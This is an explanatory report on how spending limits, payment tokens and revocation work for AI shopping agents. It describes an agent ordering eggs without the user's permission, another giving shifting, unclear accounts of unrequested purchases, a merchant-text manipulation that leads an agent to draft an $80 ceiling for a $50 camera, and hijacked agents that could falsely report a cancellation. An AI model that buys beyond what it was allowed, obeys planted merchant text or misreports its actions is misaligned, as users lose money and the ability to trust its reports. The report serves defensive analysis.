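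A more precise request can prevent some mistakes that a limit can't. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models bought coffee and had to request each product detail separately. With a vague goal, they chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29% when each request carried a simulated cost of $10. They often didn't look up the package weight. When the goal specified the lowest price by weight, they succeeded in 83% of sessions despite the cost. Real agents don't pay $10 for each product detail, but a developer who wants to save time or computing costs may give them a similar reason to skip some.

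### Taking the first offer

In ACES and PriceBench, the agent sees all the options at once. In some markets, it has to ask for offers and decide how long to wait. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors and messaged them. The businesses' agents replied with proposals, and the customers' agents could accept one and pay.

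Every model tested strongly favored the first proposal it received. Responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. Suppose an agent buying shoes contacts two shops. One immediately offers a pair for $149, and the other offers the same pair for $119 a minute later. If the agent accepts the first offer, its user pays $30 more than necessary, and the payment is still within the $150 ceiling.

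PriceBench doesn't show whether newer models have overcome this. Its agents compared hotels side by side, so they never had to choose between accepting an offer and waiting for another. A model that ignores the order of a list may still accept an offer too early.

### Two unrequested egg orders

The best-known mistaken purchase by an agent happened in February 2025, when the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, and it then ordered a dozen eggs without his permission. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms, lists the charge as $31.43. OpenAI told the Washington Post, which published Fowler's article, that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was introducing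 stricter confirmation requirements.

A $15 ceiling would have stopped this purchase and a $150 ceiling would not, but someone who only wants to compare prices has no reason to set a ceiling. A token system could still have helped, because Visa requires an instruction that the user has authenticated before it releases credentials. A price comparison doesn't need one, so the agent would have had nothing to pay with. This protection disappears if the agent is logged in to a shop that has the user's card on file.

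*AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a more recent case, which involved a whole grocery order. Matt Smith, an investor, gave his agent a photo of his shopping list, which didn't include eggs. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart, and Smith received all 72. The agent first suggested that it had misread the list, then said it could find no reason for adding them. The evidence is a screenshot that Smith posted, so the cause remains unknown.

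Limits on the merchant, its category and the total would probably have allowed the eggs, since Smith was buying groceries. A list of permitted items could have excluded them, but somebody would have had to make that list from the photo. If the agent had made it, the agent could have added eggs to the list as easily as to the cart. Smith also checked out the cart himself without noticing the eggs.

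### A ceiling for shoes listed at $142

Users can also cause errors by setting a ceiling that doesn't match what they want. Suppose a buyer asks for running shoes under $150, and the agent finds a pair listed at $142. Shipping costs $8, and the buyer's state charges 8% sales tax on both. The total is ($142 + $8) × 1.08 = $162, so a $150 ceiling blocks a pair the buyer would have been happy with.

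The highest list price that fits under a ceiling *C* at this shop is *C* / 1.08 − $8.

| Ceiling | Highest list price | What happens to the $142 pair |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $130.89 | The payment fails |
| $162 | $142.00 | The payment goes through with nothing to spare |
| $200 | $177.19 | The payment goes through, with room for about $35 of unwanted extras before tax |

When the payment fails, the agent can ask the buyer for a higher limit, which takes the buyer some time. It may instead look for something cheaper, such as a pair with worse reviews listed at $129, which comes to $147.96, and the payment succeeds. A limit that is too low can therefore block a good purchase and lead the agent to make a worse one.

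Even with a ceiling of exactly $162, the agent could spend any unused allowance for tax and shipping on a more expensive pair. If shipping is free, it could buy a pair listed at $150, or one listed at $162 if the state also has no sales tax.

Whether to raise the ceiling depends on how often the agent errs and what an error costs. Suppose the right shoes are worth $180 to the buyer, who therefore gains $18 by getting them for $162. If *q* is the chance that the agent buys the wrong pair at that price, and *L* is the loss when it does, a higher ceiling is worth it when:

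*(1 − q) × $18 > q × L*

If the shop doesn't accept returns and the wrong pair is useless to the buyer, *L* is $162, and the higher ceiling pays off only if the agent errs less than 10% of the time. If the buyer can return the shoes at a cost of $15 in postage and trouble, the higher ceiling pays off at any error rate below about 55%. In Visa's test, at least 29% of the purchases came from failed runs. At that rate, raising the ceiling makes sense for shoes the buyer can return but not for a final sale. A buyer who states every requirement at the start would probably see fewer errors than Visa did.

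The return policy can thus matter more than a few dollars' difference in the price ceiling, but Visa's purchase instruction has no dedicated field for it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when an agent should buy without asking, varies the conditions of a purchase in more than a dozen ways, including a final sale, a poor match to the user's taste, and a suspiciously low price from an unrated seller. Only one of these variations puts the price above the user's stated ceiling.

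## How can the limits fail to apply?

A $150 limit on the running shoes protects the buyer only if someone sets it correctly and checks it on every payment. The agent's software might leave the limit out, or the agent might write $200 on the form that the user approves. The wallet might release a token without comparing the price with the limit. Even if the wallet compares them, an agent or a thief might use the same approval for a second pair.

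Nearly all the public evidence on these failures concerns the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), because anyone can read its specification and sample code. Visa and Mastercard don't publish the equivalent parts of their systems.

### A mandate without limits

If an open mandate in AP2 leaves out the price limit, a $1,500 purchase passes the check just as a $150 one would. A misspelled price limit blocks the payment, because the check fails when the verifier doesn't recognize a constraint.

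The sample agent that Louck and colleagues found to have empty constraints is safe enough while the user approves each finished cart, but a developer might turn it into an agent that shops without that approval. A wallet could guard against this by refusing any open mandate that has no amount ceiling, though AP2 doesn't require it to.

### When the agent drafts its own limits

In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that is supposed to restrain it. The agent passes the draft to the trusted surface, which shows it to the user for approval. The specification doesn't cover how the agent turns a conversation into limits. Although AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, the user may be the only one who checks the draft.

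*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) demonstrated an attack on this step. A user asks a shopping agent for a camera costing no more than $50. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which compares the draft limits with the user's request and is supposed to object if they are looser. A recent change to the checking agent's prompt lets it accept looser limits if the circumstances seem to justify them.

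A dishonest merchant exploits this by claiming in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. Its price quote gives a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies this into a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no payee list, and the checking agent does not object. The user sees a camera with an expected price of $50 and an $80 ceiling, described as room for checkout costs, and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera.

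All the later checks pass because $80 is within the limit the user signed. The attack depends on the weakened prompt and the user's approval. The demonstration doesn't measure how often real users would approve, but many might, since hotels and fuel pumps also reserve more than the expected price.

Aviv and colleagues propose using ordinary program code, rather than a language model, to decide whether a draft is too loose. Text from a merchant could supply a price but could never raise a ceiling or remove a restriction. The trusted surface would show the exact maximum, point out a missing payee list, and reject a ceiling above the user's own limit. For that last check, the user's limit has to come from somewhere other than the agent, most simply by having the user type in the $50.

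Limits can also be wrong without an attack. AP2's documentation defines the amount ceiling as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Suppose a developer writes the shoe buyer's $150 limit as 15000, meaning cents. A verifier whose developer followed the example would read this as $15,000. The opposite mistake would turn $150 into $1.50 and block the purchase, so someone would soon notice it.

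The agent may also ask for a higher limit later. Nobody can edit a signed AP2 mandate without invalidating the signature, so a higher limit requires a new mandate and a new approval. Visa lets the agent update an instruction but hasn't published which updates need new approval from the user. Even when the user must approve the change, the agent writes the request. If the $150 limit blocks a pair of shoes that costs $162 with shipping and tax, the agent might ask for $200, and a user who wants the shoes may agree without noticing the extra $38. The approval screen could make this easier to notice by showing the old limit, the new limit and the price together.

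### What a passkey approval proves

The user's device signs with a passkey only after the user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint. The signature proves that someone who could unlock the device approved a request, and that the request came through the website or app for which the passkey was created. If the signature covers the spending limits, any later change to them is detectable.

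The signature doesn't prove that the screen showed those limits, that the user read them, or that they match what the user originally asked for. In Visa's system, the passkey prompt may show only a description or a merchant name, according to Basis Theory, so the user might approve the $150 threshold without seeing it in the prompt.

A wallet could show the user one amount and sign another. In an example from AP2's documentation, the agent sends the wallet a request in two parts. One defines the confirmation screen, which shows a pet rabbit for $150, and the other contains the mandates to be signed, also for $150. If a wallet displayed the first part and signed the second without comparing them, a hostile agent could show the user $150 and get a signature for $1,500. Such a wallet would violate AP2, which requires the trusted surface to display the contents of the mandate, but a merchant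 who received the mandate couldn't detect the violation from the signature.

AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign the mandate with its own key. That signature proves even less, because it shows only that the provider's system issued the mandate. Everyone else has to trust that the provider obtained the user's consent.

### Fourteen flaws in AP2 and its sample code

Even correct limits fail if nobody checks them, or if the software that checks them is faulty. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) reports 33 flaws in three systems that agents use to buy things. None depends on which language model the agent runs, so a better model wouldn't fix them. Fourteen are in AP2 version 0.2.0. Louck compared Google's Python and Go sample code for AP2 to distinguish mistakes in one sample from more general problems.

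| Where the flaw is | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Python sample only | 3 | The merchant's checkout accepts requests from anyone; the wallet gives a credential to any caller with a valid mandate |
| Both samples, or code they share | 8 | Two requests can redeem the same token; the budget calculation can go wrong; simultaneous payments can corrupt the record of repeat purchases |
| Specification | 3 | The wallet trusts the email address in a request; verifiers don't have to reject old one-time codes; payee limits go unenforced |

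Of the eleven flaws outside the Python-only group, the three in the specification are more serious, because a company can follow the specification correctly and still have them. The other eight are in the sample code and affect only companies that use the code or make the same mistakes. Louck argues that all eleven persist in any implementation, which seems too strong for the eight in the sample code.

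The claim that AP2 fails to enforce payee limits is probably too broad. If a mandate contains a list of allowed payees, AP2's specification requires the payee to be on it, and AP2's software always enforced such lists in the later tests by Louck and colleagues. The gap may mainly concern mandates without a list.

Louck found the AP2 flaws by reading the code and confirmed only one, the open merchant checkout, on a running system. This is good evidence that the code allows these failures, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost money because of them.

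Louck also tested whether a token can be redeemed twice. The sample code checks whether a token has been used, makes the payment, and only then marks the token as used. Louck reproduced the token store and sent it two requests at once, in 200 trials for each setup. When one process handled both requests, the token was never redeemed twice. With two processes, both requests succeeded in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and marking was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. Both always succeeded when Louck synchronized the requests. Online shops commonly run many processes, so they can take little reassurance from the single-process result.

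Redeeming a token twice could turn one approved $139 purchase into two, for a total of $278. Checking the token and marking it as used in a single step prevented this in all 200 trials. It also worked when four copies of the checking software shared one record of used tokens.

Louck reported the flaws to Google on July 6, 2026, and separately filed three security advisories on GitHub. Google's reward program for open-source software declined the AP2 reports because of their tier, which doesn't settle whether the flaws are real. Louck's paper records no fixes for them, although the Go sample already handles the three Python-only cases correctly. CoralOS, another system in the study, has since fixed a similar flaw in its budget check.

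### Forty-eight threats and five demonstrations

Aviv and colleagues cast a wider net in their analysis of AP2, which also covers how companies combine its parts. They compiled 48 threats and considered five architectures:

- one shopping agent and one merchant agent
- the same two agents, each with its own server for tools such as price lookups
- teams of agents on both sides
- a marketplace that stands between the agent and many sellers
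- a single tool server that both sides share.

They rated eight threats as high in at least one architecture. To do so, they used a scoring system that averages two numbers from 0 to 10. One is a standard measure of how severe a software flaw is. The other measures how far the attack involves features typical of AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use. The score is:

*score = 0.97 × (severity + agent features) / 2*

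The factor of 0.97 reflects that the attacks were demonstrated rather than seen in real use. Scores of 7.0 or more count as high. Misleading an agent before it drafts a mandate has a severity of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5, which gives a final score of 7.2. Reusing a mandate is more severe, at 8.9, but its agent score is only 4.0 with a single shopping agent and 5.0 with a team, so its final score is 6.3 or 6.7. Reuse misses the high category only because it depends less on AI. The eight high ratings do not rank attacks by how much money they could cost.

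The ratings are at least consistent. When eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats, their answers led to the same category as the original ratings in 111 of 120 cases.

The five demonstrations together cover all eight threats rated high. One demonstration is the camera purchase, and three of the others exploit checks that are missing or too weak.

A competitor of a camera shop runs a tool on a shared server, with a name much like the official price tool's. Some agents send their price requests to the competitor's tool by mistake, revealing details of purchases in progress. The competitor uses these details to call functions reserved for other parties, and the wallet responds because it checks which connection a request arrived on but not the caller's role.

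If a wallet stores the payment tokens of several merchants' customers together without recording which merchant each token belongs to, a small merchant could submit the reference numbers of other purchases and receive a token belonging to a rival's customer.

A fraudster with a stolen card can run their own shopping agent, which falsely reports that the purchase is low-risk and that the cardholder has already passed an additional identity check. The wallet and the payment processor accept the report and skip the check. Under AP2's specification, the trusted surface collects this risk data, but in the reference implementation the shopping agent fills it in, and nobody verifies where it came from.

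Aviv and colleagues suggest tying each tool name to one server, recording the merchant with every token, and accepting risk data only if an authorized source has signed it. These techniques are established, so the main difficulty is getting every company to use them.

To help developers find such flaws, they wrote a scanner, which detected 14 of the 18 threats they tested it on. One it missed was misleading text in a system with a team of agents, the kind of manipulation used in the camera attack. No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so they ran the attacks and the scanner on a system they built. The results don't show how common these flaws are in real products.

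### One approval, two payments

If an agent gets no reply to an approval and sends it again, its user may pay twice. An attacker can resend an approval deliberately, or send it to a different shop. Companies' debugging logs sometimes contain approvals that are still valid, so the attacker may not need to break into anything important to get one.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in the first version of AP2. Under the specification, mandates had signatures and expiry times, but verifiers didn't have to remember which mandates they had already accepted. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, proposed a gateway between agents and merchants to perform two more checks.

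One check is called *context binding*. The signed mandate contains a code computed from the circumstances in which it may be used:

*code = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope)*

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data into a short code, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. The gateway recomputes the code from the request it receives. If someone has redirected the approval to another shop, the codes don't match and the gateway rejects the payment.

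The other check uses a *nonce*, a single-use number in each mandate. The gateway checks whether the nonce is new and records it in a single step, so two simultaneous requests with the same nonce can't both pass.

Lan and colleagues tested the checks separately and together in simulated traffic.

| Checks | Approval sent twice to the same shop | Approval redirected to another shop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
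| Nonce added | Rejected | Accepted |
| Context binding added | Accepted | Rejected |
| Both added | Rejected | Rejected |

Neither the nonce nor context binding is enough alone, because a redirected approval may reach the wrong shop with its nonce unused, and a second payment at the right shop has the same context as the first.

These results follow almost directly from the design, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers reuse approvals in practice. The finding that the checks are fast and need little memory is more informative. At 10,000 payments a second, verification averaged about 3.8 milliseconds, and the largest record of used nonces needed about 12 megabytes of memory.

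In the proposed design, the gateway remembers each nonce for 60 seconds and rejects any mandate older than that. If a company kept the 60-second memory but accepted mandates for an hour, a thief could wait a minute and use a mandate again. The gateway also records the nonce before it forwards the payment. If the payment then fails, the agent needs a new mandate, which is inconvenient but safer than risking a second charge. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that neither the nonce check nor the age limit helps when someone manipulates a legitimate agent into making an unwanted purchase.

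Google released version 0.2 of AP2 in April 2026, which strengthened protection against reuse. It ties a closed mandate to one checkout and an open mandate to one agent's key, so redirecting an approval to another shop should fail. Protection against repeated purchases under one open mandate is weaker, because AP2 leaves it mainly to the agent's own code. After each successful purchase, that code is supposed to reduce what the mandate still allows, but an attacker who controls the agent can bypass it.

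An attacker may also be able to make an agent use the old version of AP2, which lacks the new protections. In the remaining demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, an attacker answers the agent's search for a merchant and offers a version identifier that differs from the official one by one character. An agent that accepts near matches then falls back to the old version, and every later signature check still passes. The agent can prevent this by requiring an exact match and refusing to fall back.

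### Which flaws could affect card network tokens?

None of these studies tested Visa's or Mastercard's tokens, and Aviv and colleagues didn't measure how their attacks would affect payments on a card network. But the published descriptions of Visa's system give some indication of which flaws could also occur there.

| Failure | Where it occurs in AP2 | Could it affect Visa's tokens? |
|---|---|---|
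| A limit is missing | Specification and user-present sample | Not the amount or expiry time, which are compulsory, but the merchant can be missing |
| The agent drafts loose limits | Any system in which the agent writes the mandate | Yes, since the agent's company submits the purchase instruction |
| The user doesn't see the limit they approve | Wallets that display one thing and sign another | Possibly, since the passkey prompt may show only a description or a merchant |
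| The wallet accepts requests from the wrong party | Python sample | Less likely, since Visa checks the agent's signature at credential release |
| One customer's token goes to another merchant | Wallets that serve many merchants | Possibly, at intermediaries that handle many companies' agents |
| A token pays twice | Both samples | Unclear, since Visa's guide doesn't describe credentials as single-use |
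| An approval works at another shop | First version of the specification | Unclear, since Visa hasn't published how it matches merchants at authorization |

The faults in AP2's sample code are the least likely to carry over to Visa's and Mastercard's systems, because both companies run their own systems and have decades of experience with duplicate payments. Loosely drafted limits are the most likely problem to carry over, because they don't depend on any particular code. For example, a card network can enforce an $80 ceiling correctly but can't tell that the user asked for $50.

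Flaws may also arise between systems that each work correctly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break a protocol's rules, on AP2 and three other protocols. One of these, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, uses tokens with limits on the amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and time, much like those of the card networks. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the agent might do anything the protocol allowed, and tested whether the payment and delivery still matched what the user had authorized.

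The researchers found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across the four protocols and reproduced 46 known or test cases. For each confirmed case, they showed that adding a missing link between two steps to their model removed the problem. They reported the findings to the protocols' maintainers, who were still investigating or fixing several when the paper appeared in September 2026. This kind of analysis needs a detailed specification, so outside researchers can't yet do the same for the card networks' own checks.

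## How is a token revoked, and what does revocation leave untouched?

Suppose the shoe buyer finds two charges of $139, realizes the agent has bought the same pair twice, and wants to stop it from buying a third. The buyer could cancel the purchase instruction, block the token or cancel the card, and each of these stops different payments. None of them refunds the $139 for the second pair.

### Five things the user might want to stop

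| Target | Who can revoke it | How | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase instruction | The user, through the agent's company | A cancel request to Visa | New credentials for that purchase | Other instructions, and perhaps credentials that Visa has already released |
| One token | The issuer, and often the agent's company | The network's token service | New payments with that token | The card and its other tokens |
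| The agent's access to a wallet | The user or the wallet's operator | The wallet's own settings | New credentials from that wallet | Credentials the agent already has, and cards in other wallets |
| The agent's registration | The card network | The network's registry | New credentials for all of the agent's users | Perhaps credentials the network has already released |
| The card | The issuer, at the cardholder's request | A phone call or the banking app | Purchases with the old card number | Tokens that the issuer moves to the new card |

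A narrow revocation is less disruptive, but it makes it easier to leave something active by mistake. Crossmint, which supplies payment software for agents, lets a user revoke a single *order intent*, its name for a permission to buy, while the saved card and the agent stay active. A user who has given the agent three permissions has to revoke all three. Deleting the saved card is a separate request, according to Crossmint's *Remove cards*.

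Removing an agent's registration has a much wider effect. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* reports that Mastercard registers agents before they can pay on its network. Visa has its own registry. Removing a hijacked agent would protect all of its users at once, including those who hadn't noticed a problem, but it would also interrupt legitimate purchases. If the agent used an intermediary's shared identifier, removing that identifier could cut off other companies' agents too. The networks' public documentation doesn't explain how a user or a bank can ask for an agent to be removed.

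The agent's token may keep working after the user cancels the card. When a bank replaces a card, it can link the existing tokens to the new number, so that the customer doesn't have to add the new card to every phone and shop. Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management* describes this for a card that is about to expire, and Visa also lets banks update the card number. A bank may treat the tokens differently if it replaces the card because of fraud. Still, a user who wants to cut off the agent should ask the bank to delete the agent's token as well as send a new card.

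### Cancelling an instruction at Visa

In Visa's developer guide, the agent sends the request to cancel an instruction, which is its permission to spend. The request identifies the instruction and the device and includes evidence that the cardholder authenticated. The guide presents cancellation as a step for customers who have decided not to buy, rather than as an emergency stop. Cancelling an instruction requires slightly more evidence than creating one, because an identifier that the sample takes from the passkey response is optional for creation but compulsory for cancellation.

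Requiring authentication keeps a stranger from cancelling someone else's purchases. But a user who has lost the phone that holds their passkey may not be able to cancel this way.

A successful cancellation returns the instruction's reference number, but not a status or the time the cancellation takes effect. The guide has no request that the agent's company could use afterwards to look up the instruction and confirm that it was cancelled. At Crossmint, a later lookup shows the permission as "cancelled". The guide also doesn't specify what happens to credentials that Visa has already released under the instruction.

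### Suspending or deleting the token

Blocking the token is more reliable, because the network has to look up the card behind the token for each new payment. It can refuse any new payment made with a suspended token, no matter which shop requests it or how fresh the cryptogram is.

To suspend a Mastercard token, the cardholder contacts the bank and gives the last four digits of the card number. The bank's representative searches for the card's tokens and asks Mastercard to suspend the right one. The bank can later lift the suspension or delete the token permanently. Mastercard wrote these instructions for lost phones, but its agentic tokens probably use the same service. A customer might have tokens on a phone, at several shops and with two agents, so the representative needs to see which token belongs to which agent.

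A bank's developer could easily misread the `DeleteFromConsumerApp` setting in Mastercard's delete function. When it is true, Mastercard removes the token from the cardholder's device but leaves it active on its own platform. The setting must be false for the token to be deleted from both. A bank that chose true by mistake could tell a customer that an agent's token was gone when it still worked.

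Visa also lets banks list all the tokens for a card and suspend, resume or delete them. A bank could use these functions to show each agent in its app with an off switch, but Visa's description doesn't require this. Mastercard does have a similar requirement in a related service. According to its *Revoke Consent*, merchants must include in their mobile apps a way for cardholders to withdraw consent for a particular combination of card, device and merchant.

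The agent's company may also be able to block a token. Visa's product page for AI agents lists token life-cycle management, and CyberSource's *Token Management Service* added a function for deleting a single network token in October 2024. It is less clear whether companies other than the issuer can suspend a token. J.P. Morgan's *Token lifecycle*, a guide for merchants, states that Visa doesn't allow merchants to suspend tokens. But Gr4vy, which connects merchants to payment services, offers suspension only for Visa cards. The two companies may be describing different kinds of access to Visa's service. Both let merchants delete tokens.

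A user who isn't sure what happened should probably suspend the token first, since the bank can reverse a suspension. After a deletion, the user has to set up the token again. The card itself keeps working in both cases, according to *Token Lifecycle*, a help page from the card company StraitsX.

At Stripe, the agent can revoke a shared token at any time, and Stripe then notifies both the agent and the seller. A seller that receives this notice before shipping could hold the order and check with the customer. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists four reasons why a token can stop working:

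- *consumed*, when it has reached its spending limit
- *expired*
- *resolved*, when a seller has resolved it, which Stripe doesn't explain further
- *revoked*, when whoever issued the token (here the agent's company, not the bank) has withdrawn it.

The record also shows when the token stopped working and how much money the seller has captured with it. This can help a user tell whether a disputed charge came before or after the revocation.

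### When the agent is the problem

Visa's cancel request and Stripe's revocation both go through the agent or its company. This works well when a user has changed their mind about a purchase, but not when they suspect the agent, because a hijacked agent could ignore the request, or claim to have cancelled the instruction and keep buying.

If only the language model has gone wrong, the agent's company can still offer a cancel button that runs ordinary code and bypasses the model. Crossmint's revocation request suits such a button because it carries proof of the user's own login. But if an attacker controls the company's servers, the user can't trust the button either and needs to contact someone outside the attacker's control, normally the bank. Contacting the bank may also affect who bears the loss.

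The bank can block a Visa or Mastercard token without the agent's help. A Stripe shared token exists in Stripe's systems, so the bank would probably have to block the card behind it. Stripe's page on these tokens describes revocation only by the agent, not by the buyer.

AP2 recommends that the shopping agent provide the tool for managing active mandates. Its documentation suggests a separate trusted surface could also manage them, but leaves this outside the specification. If a hijacked agent removes a mandate from the list it shows the user, the attacker can still use a copy of the mandate with the agent's key.

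The wallet would be a better place to revoke an agent's access. AP2 already makes it responsible for checking that the agent may use the payment method, so it could refuse an agent the user no longer trusts. AP2 doesn't define a request for this, so each wallet would have to design its own.

### One pair of shoes at four moments

Suppose the user approves the shoe purchase at 10:00 on Monday. The agent collects the credential at 10:20, and the issuer authorizes the $139 payment at 10:21. The shop captures the money when it ships the shoes on Wednesday.

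| When the user acts | Effect of cancelling the instruction | Effect of blocking the token |
|---|---|---|
| Monday at 10:10, before credential release | Should prevent the purchase | Prevents the purchase |
| Monday between 10:20 and 10:21, before authorization | Unclear | Prevents the purchase if the block takes effect in time |
| Tuesday, after authorization but before capture | None on this purchase | Normally none on this purchase |
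| Thursday, after capture | None on this purchase | None on this purchase |

Visa's guide doesn't specify whether Visa checks the instruction again when the shop requests payment, so cancelling the instruction between release and authorization may come too late. Stripe, by contrast, doesn't let anyone create a payment with a revoked token.

Basis Theory counts the user's allowance as spent as soon as it issues the credential, even if the purchase never goes through. A user who cancels after that may therefore have less of the allowance left despite having bought nothing. This is inconvenient, but safer than restoring the allowance while someone might still use the old credential.

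By Tuesday, the shop normally doesn't need another approval to collect the money. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in other software. The software may check a token when it prepares an action but not when it completes it. It may also have used the token to create another token or start a job that continues without the first. Revoking only the first token doesn't stop the action or the job, or cancel the second token.

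The user can still avoid the charge by asking the shop to cancel the order before it ships. In this example, they have two days to do that, but only a minute to block the credential between its release and the authorization. But if the agent buys a gift card, the shop may capture the money and email the code within seconds, leaving the user no time to cancel.

After capture, the user has to ask for a refund or dispute the charge. This is when they are most likely to notice a permitted but unwanted purchase, for example when the wrong shoes arrive. Revoking the token then can prevent another bad purchase only if the token is reusable.

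### Subscriptions and refunds

Visa's instructions can repeat weekly. Suppose an agent has signed the user up for a $12 box of socks every week. If the agent collects a new credential for each box, cancelling the instruction should stop the next payment. But if the shop has stored the token and charges it directly, cancelling the instruction may not stop the charges. The user then has to cancel with the shop or have the bank block the token.

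Blocking the token doesn't cancel the subscription. The shop might ask for another card, or charge one that the user saved there earlier. J.P. Morgan suggests that merchants suspend a token when a customer pauses a subscription and delete it when the customer ends one. That works only if the customer contacts the merchant. A customer who goes to the bank instead may stop the payments but still receive goods, and perhaps bills, from the merchant.

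A Stripe shared token can also indicate that a company intends to save the payment method for later purchases made while the customer is present. Stripe's description doesn't explain whether revoking the token also removes the saved payment method.

Revoking a Stripe token shouldn't block a pending refund, because Stripe handles refunds as if the customer had given the payment method to the seller directly. If a Visa or Mastercard token has been deleted, a refund can reach the customer only if the network or issuer still knows which card the token represented. They very probably keep that record, since people replace their phones and still return things they bought with the old phone. But neither network's description of deletion covers refunds, so suspending the token until the money arrives is more cautious than deleting it.

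### Mandates that merchants can check offline

A signed mandate is harder to revoke than a card token because a merchant can verify the signature without contacting anyone, and the signature stays valid even if the user changes their mind. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that revocation is "extremely hard or even impossible" if the receiver can independently validate every part of a token. The mandate therefore has to expire soon, or the merchant has to check whether it is still in force.

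AP2 relies mainly on expiry. It recommends giving an open mandate the shortest life that lets the agent finish its task, although the expiry field is optional. The open mandates in its examples last an hour. AP2 doesn't require checking whether the user has revoked the mandate. It allows extra fields from the underlying credential format, so a developer could probably add a link to a list of revoked mandates, but merchants wouldn't have to consult it.

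Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the project's overview of its draft specification, gives these approximate lifetimes:

| Signed record | Lifetime |
|---|---|
| The credential that links the card to the user's key | 1 year |
| The user's constraints for an unattended purchase | 24 hours to 30 days |
| The user's approval of a finished basket | 15 minutes |
| The agent's signature on a purchase it has chosen | 5 minutes |

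A hijacked agent can keep signing new purchases until the user's constraints expire, despite the five-minute limit. If the user regrets a 30-day permission after one day, it could remain valid for another 29 days. The overview doesn't mention revocation and leaves key management outside the specification's scope.

Shorter lifetimes would reduce this exposure but rule out some useful tasks. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks an agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". That could take weeks, so a one-hour mandate would probably expire before the price fell.

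If merchants check a mandate's status before accepting it, the mandate can be long-lived and the user can still revoke it. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2025), a web standard for signed credentials, combines the status of many credentials in one list. At one bit per credential, a list for 100,000 mandates takes up 12.5 kilobytes before compression. Merchants can download the whole list, so they don't have to ask about a particular customer. But a merchant that downloads the list once an hour may keep accepting a mandate for up to an hour after it is revoked.

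The merchant could instead ask each mandate's issuer directly whether the mandate has been revoked. The answer would be more current, but the merchant would have to contact the issuer during every purchase, which the IETF's draft internet standard *Token Status List* (2024) is designed to avoid. The issuer could also learn where the user shops. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* considers the delay from contacting the issuer acceptable in most cases.

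Another option is a credential that stops working unless somebody keeps renewing it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which an agent's authority depends on regular signals from its parent in a hierarchy of agents. Once the signals stop, the agent can act only for a limited time. In the shoe example, the wallet could renew a one-hour permission for as long as the user wanted the agent to watch the price. The user could then stop the agent within an hour, but the agent could also miss the sale if the wallet failed.

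A mandate is less dangerous for card payments than its lifetime suggests, because the agent still needs a payment token, and the wallet or network can refuse to provide one even if the mandate is valid. AP2 also lets wallets, networks and payment processors invalidate tokens they have already issued, which it mentions as a defense against spending the same mandate twice. But they can do this on the user's behalf only if the user has a way to tell them that the agent should stop.

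### How long revocation takes

In their documentation of these functions, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe don't state how quickly revocation takes effect, and AP2 doesn't set a time for it. The total delay includes the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and the time it then takes every system to enforce the block. A reusable token without a budget can cause losses throughout that delay.

Confirmation that a revocation was received doesn't necessarily mean that it has reached every system that must enforce it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with software that gives AI agents access to files and databases, rather than with payments. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways that could allow or refuse an agent's requests. Liu and colleagues then blocked the connection between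 one receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways never received it.

In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 requests went through after the revocation. A second set of machines produced the same result. When the connection worked, no requests went through. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to the four cut-off gateways, so the share of about 50% does not estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment shows that a system can report that a revocation was delivered while half of the system still accepts the old permission.

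Liu and colleagues also tested the fault with an AI agent that chose its own actions in ten tasks. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 requests the agent made afterwards. With the fault, they allowed 344 requests, which made 145 changes to files or databases.

Liu and colleagues treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate evidence shows that no forbidden action took place during a set period. In eight test cases, a simpler rule that relied on the receivers having stored the revocation gave seven false confirmations, and relying on the gateways' confirmations alone gave five.

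Card networks are less exposed to this fault because new payments go through the network, where one record can block the token. The risk is greater when several wallets or intermediaries keep their own records of what an agent may do. The agent's app might then show that access has been revoked when only the first company has recorded the user's request.

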